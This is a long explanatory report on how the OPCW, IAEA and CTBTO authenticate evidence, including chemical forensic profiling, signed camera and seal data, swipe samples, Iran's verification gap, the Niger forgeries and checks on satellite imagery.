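The laboratory results are the same in every row, and the rows differ only in the investigators' belief about a workshop they have never seen, which no laboratory can measure. When a sample could belong to any of several classes, the OPCW's appendix suggests a cautious rule of calculating the ratio against whichever alternative fits the evidence best. If that alternative were a perfect lookalike, the ratio would fall to 1 and the match would not favor either source. But chemists can apply the rule only to sources they know about.

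How chemists compare profiles also matters. The simplest method reduces two profiles to a single similarity score. This requires less reference data, but the score doesn't reflect how rare a pattern is. Two samples that share a widespread pattern may score as high as two that share a very unusual one, although sharing the unusual pattern is much stronger evidence.

For warfare agents, most of this is still theory. The OPCW's group found no directly comparable way to calculate the weight of such evidence, and said an expert may be able to report only that two profiles are consistent with a common origin. That is why the Syrian matches are described with phrases like "strongly correlated" rather than a ratio.

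### What the OPCW still lacks

The working group had 17 members and met from January 2024 to December 2025. Many of its 19 recommendations amount to building things an outsider might assume the OPCW already had.

The OPCW has no database designed for forensics. Its central database is for identifying chemicals and leaves out many of the impurities that matter when comparing samples. The group proposed a new platform with two linked parts, one for instrument readings and one for what chemists know about the impurities typical of each production method. An impurity would count as "presumptive" if one laboratory had reported it and "confirmed" if at least two had. An earlier OPCW group recommended a profiling database in December 2019, so the OPCW has known about this gap for more than six years.

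Governments are reluctant to contribute reference data. The designated laboratories hold much of the best data, but raw readings may reveal which laboratory made a sample, and production details could help someone make a weapon. The group therefore proposed starting without raw data, anonymising what governments contribute and making the OPCW the trusted custodian. That may be the only way to get contributions, but an accused state would then find it harder to check where the reference profiles came from.

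Laboratories also have no agreed criteria for reporting forensic results. To identify a chemical, they normally use two independent methods and a pure reference sample. But there may be too little of an impurity to test by more than one method, and nobody may have a pure sample of it. The group wanted laboratories to report such findings anyway, with a statement of how certain they were, and asked the OPCW to work out common criteria with them. Until then, two laboratories may mean different things by "similar".

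A survey by the OPCW Laboratory found that designated laboratories were strong in mass spectrometry, the standard technique for identifying chemicals, but had limited capacity for isotope and metals analysis. When the OPCW added an optional trace sample to its regular tests, few laboratories analysed it.

One recommendation fits awkwardly with the OPCW's usual safeguards. When two laboratories identify a chemical, neither knows the other's results. For forensic work, the group wants constant contact between investigators and laboratories, and it saw advantages in telling the chemists which agent the investigators suspect. This is practical, because a laboratory that doesn't know the question may waste effort identifying a chemical that others have already confirmed. But an accused government could reply that the chemists found the match they were told to look for. Investigators could reduce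 this problem by telling the chemists the question but not where each sample came from.

An exercise called Icarus uses that kind of blind comparison. An international network of chemical forensics specialists started it in 2024 and planned to finish in 2026. Fourteen laboratories are analysing 19 unknown samples. Nine contain a stand-in for a nerve agent, and the laboratories must work out which of these came from the same source. The other ten contain one of two starting materials, five samples of each, which the laboratories try to link to the finished product. Three designated laboratories made the samples, using both a common method and alternatives, and the organisers kept their own team apart from the chemists doing the blind analysis.

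The laboratories will also pool their results, so that the organisers can compare single laboratories' answers with those of a joint international team. The OPCW's April 2026 report described this design but gave no results. The most useful result for an inspectorate would be the number of false matches, because a false match could support a wrongful accusation. Even a very low number would not settle how well chemists can match real agents that have spent several days in the open.

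### AI and the reference library

A chemical profile may contain thousands of measurements, too many to compare by eye, so machine learning is an obvious tool. Most chemists in this field still use older statistical methods, which combine many measurements into a few and are fairly easy to inspect. Newer models have done well on other problems. One learned from a large public library to recognise chemicals resembling fentanyl, including some that were not in the library.

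With warfare agents, the danger is that a model will pick up chance differences between samples that don't reflect their source. Suppose chemists have three samples from each of two sources and measure 2,000 impurities in each sample. Even if all the measurements were random, each impurity would have a 10% chance of separating the two sources perfectly, so about 200 would do so by luck. With ten samples from each source, the expected number falls to about 0.02. The OPCW's group gave at least three reference samples per source as an example of a criterion for its database. That may be all the OPCW can get, but it is too few for an automated search through thousands of impurities. Chemists can catch false patterns by testing the model on samples that weren't used to build it, if they have enough to set some aside.

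Software can also add to the reference data. The central database has only 315 entries for one important technique and 35 for another, and an unknown chemical that matches no entry can halt the analysis. A model can predict the instrument reading from a molecule's structure, and so produce entries for millions of molecules that nobody has ever made. In OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a separate expert group called this ability "transformative" for identification.

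The AI group's warnings were more general. It listed over-reliance on automated outputs as one way people could accidentally misuse AI. It also noted that off-the-shelf models cope badly with the noise and overlapping signals in chemical data, and it wanted independent checks on claims about model performance. For the declarations that states submit about their chemical activities, the OPCW's group asked for a system that preserves the originals and records every change, and a reference library needs the same protection.

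An accused state could fairly object to an identification that rested on a predicted entry, because the laboratory would have matched the sample to a calculation. The chemical forensics group asked the OPCW to mark predicted entries clearly and to try to validate them. Labels help, but people can lose them when copying data between databases. It would be safer to use predictions only to decide what to look for, then confirm the result against a real reference sample.

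Simulated profiles are an even riskier basis for likelihood ratios, though the OPCW's appendix calls them a promising way to make up for scarce data. If a model has learned from 30 real samples, 3,000 simulated ones add very little information about how often unrelated stockpiles match. They would only make the 2% in the earlier example look more certain than it is. Experts told the working group that artificially expanding a dataset amplifies any bias already in it. Simulation also can't show whether somebody has a stockpile that nobody has sampled.

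The April 2026 report contains a small example of how errors get through. According to a note in its glossary, AI helped to ensure the accuracy of the definitions. Yet the glossary defines a large language model as a program that uses knowledge bases and inference rules to mimic human experts. That describes an expert system, a much older kind of software, whereas a large language model learns patterns from large amounts of text. It's unclear whether the AI or a person made the mistake, but nobody caught it before publication. The mistake does little harm in a glossary, but a wrong entry in a reference library could go unnoticed until a case depended on it.

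## How does the IAEA know its own readings are genuine?

Other people had already handled the grenades that the OPCW's teams took over in Ukraine. The IAEA has more control over its evidence from the start because it chooses its own instruments, installs them and checks what they record. But it then leaves the instruments for months in buildings run by the state it is checking, where the operator's staff walk past them every day.

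It therefore relies on *sensor attestation*, a device's signed statement that a recording came from it, unaltered, at a stated time. Surveillance cameras are the clearest example. The IAEA had 1,133 of them in 2009. *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*, by Wagman and Nicula-Golovei, gives the latest dated count, more than 1,300 in 2021. An undated IAEA page lists over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals.

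### Inside the camera

A safeguards camera usually takes still pictures at intervals. The IAEA sets the interval so that anyone moving an item would appear in at least two pictures, which together also show the direction of travel. If a crane needs at least ten minutes to carry a cask of spent fuel out of view, a picture every five minutes is enough.

German and American support programmes developed the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS) for the IAEA, and it was due to start replacing older cameras in 2012. It protects its pictures in four ways.

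1. The image sensor, the critical electronics and the secret keys sit in a sealed core inside a tamper-indicating housing, so that anyone who opens it leaves evidence.
2. The camera signs each picture close to the sensor, before the data travel down any cable. If a recorder in the corridor did the signing, someone could swap the picture on its way there and the recorder would sign the substitute.
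3. The camera encrypts the picture. This doesn't prove where the picture came from, but it keeps outsiders from seeing the inside of a nuclear plant, which a state has good reasons to keep private.
4. An inspector later decrypts the pictures, checks the signatures and looks at what the pictures show.

The design also makes repairs easier. Outside technicians can replace other parts of the camera without risking the data's authenticity, because everything sensitive is in the sealed core.

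The last step, reviewing the pictures, takes the most labour. If 1,300 cameras each took one picture every five minutes, they would produce about 374,000 pictures a day. Inspectors long used a program called GARS, which checks authenticity and flags changes between pictures. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) presents its successor, which plays several synchronised cameras side by side, detects motion better and lets the reviewer search the metadata. Its design lets the IAEA add machine learning later. That would save time, but the software could still skip an important picture with a valid signature, so the IAEA would need to know how often it misses things.

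### Why the time matters as much as the picture

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory that has worked on safeguards equipment since the 1970s, set out three tests for surveillance video in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* (Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues). The video must come from the expected source, at the expected time, and must not have been modified.

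The second test, of when a picture was taken, guards against the reuse of old pictures. Suppose nothing happens in a storage hall on Monday, and on Tuesday somebody removes a cask. If the signature covered only the picture, somebody could submit Monday's pictures as Tuesday's. They would pass the other two tests because they came from the right camera and are unaltered. Baldwin and colleagues compared this to the film *Ocean's Eleven*, in which casino guards watch a recording while thieves are in the vault. If the signature also covers the time, the inspector can see that the pictures offered for Tuesday were taken on Monday and that Tuesday's are missing.

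The clock, like the key, therefore has to be out of the operator's reach. A clock on the wall of the hall is of little use because the operator can set it to any time.

A camera that passes all three tests can still sign a misleading picture, because the signature starts at the sensor and can't show whether someone has put a photograph of the hall in front of the lens. The IAEA can reduce this risk by placing cameras in each other's view. In 2011 it was also developing a laser range finder for its older cameras to counter this kind of tampering.

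Sandia's engineers proposed a more ambitious check for places such as *hot cells*, the shielded rooms where operators handle highly radioactive material. A camera there has to sit behind the shielding and view the cell through a pipe several metres long, which leaves more room for interference. The system would shine spots of light into the scene, changing their colour, position and timing in ways that nobody at the plant could predict. Software would then check that each picture shows the expected spot. An old recording would fail because its spots would be wrong or missing.

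They built a mock-up with a distance of about two metres and lights of four colours. A blue spot was plainly visible on a toolbox in a bright room, but they had not yet automated the detection. Two years later, Haddal, Blair and Finch wrote in *International Nuclear Safeguards and Sandia National Laboratories (SNL)* that a prototype and field trials still depended on further funding.

Generative AI makes little difference here, because a forger who can invent footage of the hall instead of reusing an old recording still has no key to sign it with. The only way around the signature is to put the fake scene in front of the lens, in a room that other cameras may also be recording.

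### Seals

The IAEA also puts seals on containers, cabinets and its own equipment. Inspectors have to check the container and the wire as well as the seal, since an intruder might go through the container wall instead.

The oldest type of seal in wide use is a metal cap on a wire. Before attaching it, the IAEA photographs the random scratches and smears of solder inside the cap. An inspector later cuts the seal off and takes it to Vienna, where staff compare the cap with the photograph. Around 2011 they were checking about 20,000 of these a year by eye, and the IAEA was working on a laser method to replace this. Other seals also rely on random patterns that would be very hard to copy, such as the arrangement of fibre ends in a cut optical cable, or metal discs scattered inside a bolt, which inspectors read under water with ultrasound.

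All of these seals are passive, so an inspector who finds one broken knows that it broke since the last visit, but not exactly when. Electronic seals fix this. The Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) sends a pulse of light round a fibre-optic loop about eight times a second and records the date, time and duration of every opening. If someone opens the housing, the seal deletes its secret keys so that nobody can use it to produce a convincing message that all is well. A small emergency battery, with a life of about ten years, ensures that the seal always has enough power to delete the keys.

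| Device | How an inspector recognises it | What an inspector learns about time |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap seal | Scratches and solder marks, compared with an earlier photograph | Interference happened between two visits |
| Passive fibre-optic seal | Pattern of fibre ends and reflective particles | Interference happened between two visits |
| Electronic seal (EOSS) | Secret keys inside the seal | Date, time and duration of each opening |
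| NGSS camera | Secret keys inside the sealed core | Time of each picture |

Electronic seals are not always the best choice. *The ESARDA Working Group on Containment and Surveillance* (Gonçalves, Funk and Richter, around 2010) reports how a European working group compared three types of seal for the lid of a spent-fuel cask. Across seven requirements, the electronic seal of the time (the forerunner of EOSS) scored 4.5, the metal cap −1 and the fibre-optic seal −1.5. But only the metal cap met the requirement to work in a strong radiation field. The scores are rough, because the group added up points without having settled how to weigh radiation doses against cost and reliability.

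Either a thief or a forklift can break a seal's wire, so when inspectors find a broken seal, they look at the camera pictures from the same period. If those are inconclusive, they measure the material again.

### Sending the data to Vienna

The IAEA has monitored some sites remotely since 1997. In 2010 it received data from 140 surveillance systems and 93 radiation monitors, and it thought the total might double within five years. The data travel over ordinary internet, telephone or satellite links, with a signature and encryption to protect them.

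Remote monitoring also helps the IAEA notice problems sooner. Every night its data centre collects reports on whether each device is working, and its software checks for missing or black pictures. Cameras sign black pictures as well as clear ones, so without that check a power cut in the hall could leave weeks of pictures that are authentic but show nothing. The IAEA developed a battery-powered light for the same reason.

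The state has to agree to remote transmission, and the connection can fail, so cameras also keep a local copy. A lost connection then delays the evidence but doesn't necessarily destroy it.

### Sharing equipment with the operator

A plant operator may want a camera in the same hall as the IAEA, and sharing one avoids doubling the number of cameras, cables and holes in the walls. Digital signatures make sharing possible because the operator or a national inspectorate can check the pictures with the public key but can't sign new ones. In an older system where both sides held the same secret key, either could have forged a recording and blamed the other.

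The IAEA doesn't normally share detailed safeguards data with individual states. It makes exceptions case by case, with approval from the head of its safeguards department, and requires that sharing not weaken its ability to reach its own conclusions.

Sharing an instrument that belongs to the operator is harder. Sandia's Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), under development since 2008, branches the signal close to the operator's sensor, so that the inspectorate gets its own trusted copy and the operator can be confident that nothing sensitive leaves the plant. By 2016 it had completed a trial at a working nuclear facility. EDAS protects the reading after it leaves the sensor, but it can't show that the operator has calibrated the sensor honestly or pointed it at the right tank, so inspectors still need their own measurements to check those things.

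### Recognising a camera by its noise

The IAEA cannot always sign data at the sensor. In strong radiation it may have to use a simple analogue camera head, connected by cable to electronics somewhere safer, and the cable carries no digital data to sign.

In 2013 the IAEA began testing a chip that monitors the cable for changes. It also looked at identifying a camera from its pictures. In any image sensor, some pixels respond to light slightly more strongly than others, which leaves a faint fixed pattern in every picture, and this pattern is different for each sensor. Pictures also contain random noise, which changes from one to the next. Averaging 100 pictures cuts the noise to about a tenth but keeps the fixed pattern, so an analyst can extract the pattern and compare it with that of a known camera.

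Simlinger, Rocchi and Hadfi (2014), in *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data*, reported promising preliminary tests on pictures from NGSS cameras and called for more tests. The method would help with the first of Sandia's tests, the right source, but not the second, because Monday's pictures carry the same pattern as Tuesday's. It is also weaker than a signature in principle, because every picture the camera takes contains the pattern, whereas a secret key never leaves the housing.

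### Swipe samples

Cameras and seals cover places that a state has declared. To look for undeclared activities, inspectors wipe surfaces with small cotton cloths to collect dust that may contain uranium or plutonium particles. The IAEA took 322 environmental samples in 2009.

A laboratory can measure the enrichment of a uranium oxide particle one thousandth of a millimetre across, which weighs about five trillionths of a gram. Enrichment is the share of the isotope uranium-235, which is about 0.7% in natural uranium and around 90% in weapons-grade material. A speck of dust carried on an inspector's sleeve from another plant could lead to a false accusation, so most of the procedure is meant to keep stray particles out of the samples.

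Staff assemble sampling kits of unused cloths, gloves and bags in a clean laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Inspectors usually work in pairs. One touches only the cloth and the surface, while the other handles the bags and the paperwork. Each cloth goes into its own bag, and the bags go into an outer one. The IAEA can also take swipes from the inspectors and their equipment beforehand, to show that any particles found didn't come from them.

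Back at Seibersdorf, staff replace the name of the site with a code and screen the cloths for radioactivity. They then send some to laboratories in several countries and keep others in reserve. The chemists don't know which country a cloth came from, so they can't skew a result to help or harm a particular government. The IAEA also tests the laboratories with cloths whose contents it already knows.

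The OPCW's rule that two laboratories must report the same chemical doesn't work well for the IAEA's swipe samples. Two cloths wiped across the same shelf carry different particles, and one may hold the only highly enriched speck in the room, so a second laboratory that finds nothing doesn't necessarily contradict the first. When results differ, the IAEA can examine the reserve cloths or go back and take more samples.

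Disputes about swipe samples have mostly been about where the particles came from rather than whether the samples were real. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. The IAEA obtained parts from Pakistan for comparison, and in 2005 it reported that the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the particles.

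Syria had a less convincing explanation for the uranium particles that inspectors found in 2008 at Dair Alzour, where Israel had destroyed a building the year before. It said the particles came from the Israeli missiles, but the IAEA judged this unlikely because their composition and shape didn't fit uranium munitions. In both cases the custody procedure kept the argument on a question that scientists could investigate. If the sampling kits had been contaminated, each government could have blamed the inspectors instead.

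### How the test-ban organisation does it

The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, has the same problem on a larger scale. Its planned worldwide network has 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and most of the stations are working. They record ground shaking, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The treaty has not entered into force, but the stations already send their data to Vienna.

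The host country usually operates the station, so a government could be running the instrument that records its own nuclear test. The CTBTO therefore protects the equipment against tampering and has stations send their readings in short blocks, each with the time and a signature. The data centre in Vienna checks the signatures as the blocks arrive.

The CTBTO differs from the IAEA in two big ways. States that have signed the treaty can obtain the CTBTO's data and analyse them, so a government that distrusts the staff in Vienna has another way to check. Most IAEA data are confidential, so other governments have to rely on the inspectors' word. The CTBTO's evidence is also harder to forge. A large underground explosion shakes seismometers on several continents, and a forger would have to falsify data from many stations in many countries consistently. An IAEA camera may be one of only two or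 three instruments that could have recorded a cask being moved.

The CTBTO still can't use data it doesn't receive. On 8 August 2019 an explosion killed several people at a Russian military test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea. Within days, four Russian stations that detect radioactive particles stopped transmitting. Russian officials said that sending the data was voluntary. Some of the stations later resumed transmitting and began to send the missing data. The CTBTO could use the signatures to check whether those data were genuine, but not to find out why the stations had stopped. Stations outside Russia partly made up for the missing data, since wind carries particles across borders.

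### Iran

Iran is the hardest current case, though it has little to do with forgery. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA installed extra equipment in Iran, some of it to monitor the machines that make parts for centrifuges, the spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal. Some cameras went on recording, but Iran kept the recordings.

In June 2021 an attack damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj. Iran later showed inspectors the remains of the IAEA's cameras, but the storage unit from the camera destroyed in the attack was missing. Any pictures it held were lost, even if they had been digitally signed. Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs had exploited the cameras, a suggestion that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called absurd.

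In June 2022 Iran had all the monitoring equipment connected with the nuclear deal removed, including 27 cameras. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Agency then lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges and some of their parts, its heavy water and its uranium ore concentrate, and cannot restore it. Inspectors can count the centrifuges that Iran shows them, but they have no record of how many it has made since then, so they can't tell whether the count is complete.

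The uranium itself remained under ordinary safeguards until June 2025. Inspectors were at the Fordow enrichment plant on 10 June. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the Agency planned to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June. That day, Iran's foreign minister wrote that his country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials, and Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer. The IAEA stopped its inspections, the United States later joined the bombing, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the Agency.

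The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), and the other 8 kg or so was estimated. By June 2026 the Agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, of what kind, or where. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

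The position had not improved by November 2026, when Grossi told the IAEA's board that the only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the Agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. The IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In September, the four governments had proposed a board resolution to take the formal step that the IAEA's statute requires after a finding of non-compliance, as they explained in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards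 Agreement in Iran* (2026).

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming his country for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. He has a point about how the gap began, since the IAEA withdrew its inspectors because of the bombing. American and Israeli forces attacked again in February 2026. Iran also told the Agency that talks on inspections could not proceed under the threat of more attacks.

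But the attacks don't explain the whole gap. The IAEA listed ten declared facilities, not counting the three units at Bushehr, that the June 2025 strikes had not touched. Inspectors had not visited any of the ten in the months before the agency's June 2026 report. The four governments say Grossi has repeatedly made clear that no technical reason now prevents access to the damaged sites. Iran's stated reasons are about security and law, and they don't establish where the uranium is.

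Inspectors may be able to repair part of the damage by measuring the uranium Iran presents and comparing it with the starting figure of 440.9 kg. They have no such figure for the unrecorded centrifuges. Some of the uranium could have been buried or scattered by the bombing, however. The Associated Press reported that Grossi thought the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. At that rate, if a tenth of the stock were missing, inspectors would have to decide whether one bomb's worth was under the rubble or somewhere else.

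Any IAEA camera or electronic seal that survived in the damaged plants may still hold signed records, which inspectors could check as soon as they got in. Those records would cover only the time until the device stopped. Iran could also offer its own security footage and transfer records for the missing months, but no IAEA device signed them, so inspectors would have to judge them as they would any other government's files.

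## How are documents and satellite pictures from others checked?

Like Iran's own records, nearly every letter or satellite picture that one government gives inspectors about another lacks an IAEA signature. Inspectors can't trace the item's early history, so they compare it with evidence its supplier doesn't control.

### The Niger letters

In 2002 the United States and Britain accused Iraq of trying to buy uranium in Africa. The American case drew on reports based on papers that turned out to be forged. These were about half a dozen letters and other messages, supposedly between officials in Niger and Iraq, about a sale of 500 tons of uranium oxide. The IAEA asked for the evidence that September. An Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of papers in October, but the United States didn't pass them to the IAEA until February 2003. According to Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium*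 (2003), the Agency's Iraq team recognized them as fakes within a few hours.

In *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, his statement to the Security Council in March 2003, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, explained how his staff had checked papers about an alleged uranium sale from Niger to Iraq. They asked both governments, which denied the sale. They also compared the form, format, contents and signatures of the papers with those of genuine correspondence from various offices of Niger's government. The IAEA concluded, and outside experts agreed, that the papers were "in fact not authentic".

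The forgers had made elementary mistakes. One letter dated October 2000 bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a US presidential inquiry, lists flawed letterheads, odd stamps, forged signatures, misspellings and wrong titles. The document describing the agreement cited an outdated law and mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

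A forger today would probably avoid many of these errors. Generative AI writes fluent official prose, and software can easily match weekdays to dates and ministers to their terms of office. A senior IAEA official told Prospect that someone using Google could have spotted the mistakes in one letter, supposedly from Niger's president, but a forger can look up the same facts.

Comparison with unpublished correspondence should be more reliable, because a forger needs good examples of how a ministry really writes, numbers and stamps its letters. Checking whether the uranium could have been diverted is better still, because the result doesn't depend on how convincing the letters are. A French company controlled both of Niger's mines and had sold their whole output in advance to power companies in France, Japan and Spain. Another IAEA official pointed out that nobody could have diverted 500 tons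 unnoticed.

The American agencies had the papers for months before they examined them properly. State Department analysts voiced serious doubts in October 2002, but the CIA had still not checked the papers when President Bush mentioned African uranium in his State of the Union address in January. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a memo written four days after ElBaradei's statement, did not dispute his conclusion. In April the agency recalled three earlier intelligence reports after finding that they were based on the same forgeries. Until then, an official could have mistaken the reports and the papers for separate evidence of the same deal.

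ElBaradei's finding covered only the allegations based on these papers. Iraq could have sought uranium without leaving any genuine letters, and the IAEA promised to follow up new evidence. By June 2003 the CIA no longer believed that other reporting was enough to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium.

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and reject genuine papers. Iraq said the aluminium tubes it was trying to import were for rockets, and handed over designs, purchasing records and committee minutes. The IAEA checked these against interviews and samples. It found that Iraqi engineers had set the original specifications before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and concluded that the tubes were probably not for uranium centrifuges. Most US agencies disagreed, and some analysts treated the rocket explanation as a cover story. American investigators who searched Iraq after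 the invasion agreed with the IAEA.

### Iran's disputed weapons papers

The documents on Iran's past weapons work are harder to judge because nobody has found an error in them as obvious as the wrong weekday. In 2005 the IAEA learned of a collection of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings, over a thousand pages in all, that a member state had supplied. They described a uranium project known as "green salt", tests of high explosives, and changes to fit a new payload into a missile's re-entry vehicle, the part that carries the warhead.

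The Agency showed Iran some of this material in 2008. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment, calling the documents "forged" and the data "fabricated". According to the IAEA (2011), Iran concentrated on faults of form and format but confirmed that some of the people, places and organisations were real. That confirmation is only weak evidence that the documents are genuine, because a competent forger would also use real names.

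In its November 2011 report, the IAEA replied that the papers were technically complex, were consistent with one another and included the everyday correspondence of a working programme. Its staff had asked the state that supplied them about its forensic tests and underlying sources. More than ten member states had sent further information, including records of purchases, travel and payments. Global Issues' *IRAN* (2011) reported that the IAEA also had material from a foreign scientist who had worked on the programme. The Agency found that the information agreed on technical content, people, organisations and dates, and judged it "overall, credible".

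The less independent the sources are, the weaker the argument is. Suppose three sources each have one chance in five of being false. The chance that all three are false is one in 125 if they are unconnected, but one in five if they all repeat one intelligence service's file. Intelligence services share material, and outsiders could not trace each item to its origin from the IAEA's account.

American intelligence had already made this mistake over Iraq. Almost 100 reports about mobile germ-weapon factories came from a single engineer, codenamed Curveball, whom the CIA later judged a fabricator. Analysts thought three other sources confirmed his story, but the WMD Commission found problems with all three. The payment and purchase records on Iran are potentially stronger evidence than another intelligence service's summary, because a bank or supplier in a third country may hold its own copy.

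Critics have had more success challenging individual documents. Global Issues' *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (2014) reported that ElBaradei had distrusted a two-page Farsi document about a neutron initiator, a device that starts a nuclear chain reaction. The document had no chain of custody, identifiable source or official markings. Another dispute concerned a letter that had handwritten notes on the IAEA's copy but none on Iran's original. A senior IAEA official suggested that the Iranians might have whited out the notes, then that there might have been two originals. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) objected that the Agency could have asked the engineering firm that sent the letter, and that the official gave no sign that anyone had. The journalist Gareth Porter counted eight major indications that the whole collection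 was a fabrication.

The objections about custody are fair, and a judgment of "overall, credible" does not guarantee any particular page. But even if the two-page document was a fake, the IAEA had other grounds for concern. Its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues Regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had made a coordinated weapons-related effort before the end of 2003, that the work had not gone beyond studies and gaining some of the necessary skills, and that there were no credible indications of weapons work after 2009.

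In 2018 Israel announced that its agents had taken an archive of 55,000 pages and as many computer files from a warehouse in Tehran. Iran dismissed it as a fabrication. Inspectors could still test the wider allegations. Over the next few years they took swipe samples and found man-made uranium particles at three places that Iran had not declared, one of which Israel had named in public. Iran had to explain the particles whether or not the archive was genuine, though they don't prove that any page of it is.

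### Satellite pictures

Inspectors often use satellite pictures to decide where to go. In Iraq, the pictures showed the IAEA which buildings had gone up or been rebuilt since 1998, but little else. By March 2003, the agency had found no indication of renewed nuclear work in those buildings.

The best way to check a commercial satellite picture is to ask the company that took it. An inspectorate should get the original file from the company instead of relying on a cropped and labelled copy from a government or a website. The file normally comes with data on which satellite took the picture, when, at what angle and where the sun was. The company should also have a tasking record, the instruction that told the satellite to photograph that area. Many satellites' orbits are public, so an analyst can check independently whether the satellite could have seen the site at that moment.

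Getting pictures from a second supplier makes collusion or a simple mix-up less likely. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, and anyone can download the pictures free. These pictures can confirm a large fire but are useless for a claim about one vehicle, because each pixel covers an area 10 metres square. A burnt warehouse 50 metres square fills about 25 pixels, but a wrecked radar 10 metres across may fill only one. The sharpest commercial pictures, with pixels of about 30 centimetres, would show that radar in more than 1,000 pixels.

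Analysts also check whether the roads and walls in a picture match older pictures of the site, and whether the shadows fit the stated time. On level ground, a 20-metre tower casts a 20-metre shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, and a shadow of about 35 metres when the sun is at 30 degrees.

These checks are harder when the supplier is a government with its own spy satellites, since it may refuse to release original files or tasking records. In July 2014 Russia's defence ministry published satellite pictures that it said showed Ukrainian missile launchers around the time a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, compared the vegetation in them with that in commercial pictures of the same places and concluded that the Russian pictures were weeks older than claimed. Image specialists criticised Bellingcat's separate use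 of software to find traces of editing, but the vegetation comparison didn't depend on that software, and others could repeat it.

A genuine picture with the right date can still mislead. In February 2003 the United States showed the Security Council satellite pictures of an Iraqi munitions depot as evidence that Iraq was cleaning up before an inspection. Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical and biological inspectors, said the two pictures were taken several weeks apart and the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine.

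The fakes that analysts have exposed in recent wars have been fairly crude. After the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a picture circulated online that supposedly showed damage to an Indian air-defence system at the Adampur air base. The imagery analyst Damien Symon compared it with newer pictures of the base, which showed no craters, and concluded that someone had added the dark marks in the circulated picture. Other pictures were real but taken before the fighting.

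During the 2026 war with Iran, the *Tehran Times*, an Iranian newspaper, posted "before" and "after" pictures of an American radar that it said Iran had destroyed in Qatar. Researchers found that the "after" picture was an AI-altered version of a Google Earth image from the previous year, and that it showed a base in Bahrain. Cars stood in exactly the same places in both images. A better fake might have moved the cars, but it would still have been missing from the satellite image supplier's records.

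Governments can restrict the supply of commercial satellite pictures. In March 2025 the US government temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial pictures through an American government programme. An inspectorate that depends on companies from one country could lose access in the same way, so it needs suppliers in several. The IAEA particularly needs these pictures in Iran, where its inspectors can't get into the bombed plants, but a picture of a tunnel entrance can't show how much uranium is inside.

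### The Syrian archive

In October 2026 Nidal Sheikhani, who directs a Syrian centre that documents chemical attacks, told Syrian television that the country had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the former government's chemical weapons programme. Their subjects include the manufacture, storage and transport of the agents, the roles of staff at research centres, and the people who ordered attacks, according to a state news agency report, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026).

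Sheikhani, not the OPCW, gave this figure. In June, Syria's envoy to the UN had spoken of more than 60,000 pages, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026). The OPCW had announced that it had received 34 sealed boxes, according to Alyaoum24's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تعلن تسلم 34 صندوقا من وثائق البرنامج الكيميائي* (2026). One document may have many pages, so the June and October figures can't show how much the archive grew.

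Seals on the boxes protect the papers only once they are applied. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, so the papers may have been unsealed for up to 18 months before the June announcement. The new government is led by people who fought Assad and want him and his officials held responsible. Its officials could have added papers or, more easily, left some out. Russia's envoy didn't accuse them of either in June, but he questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame and said it had "long ago compromised itself".

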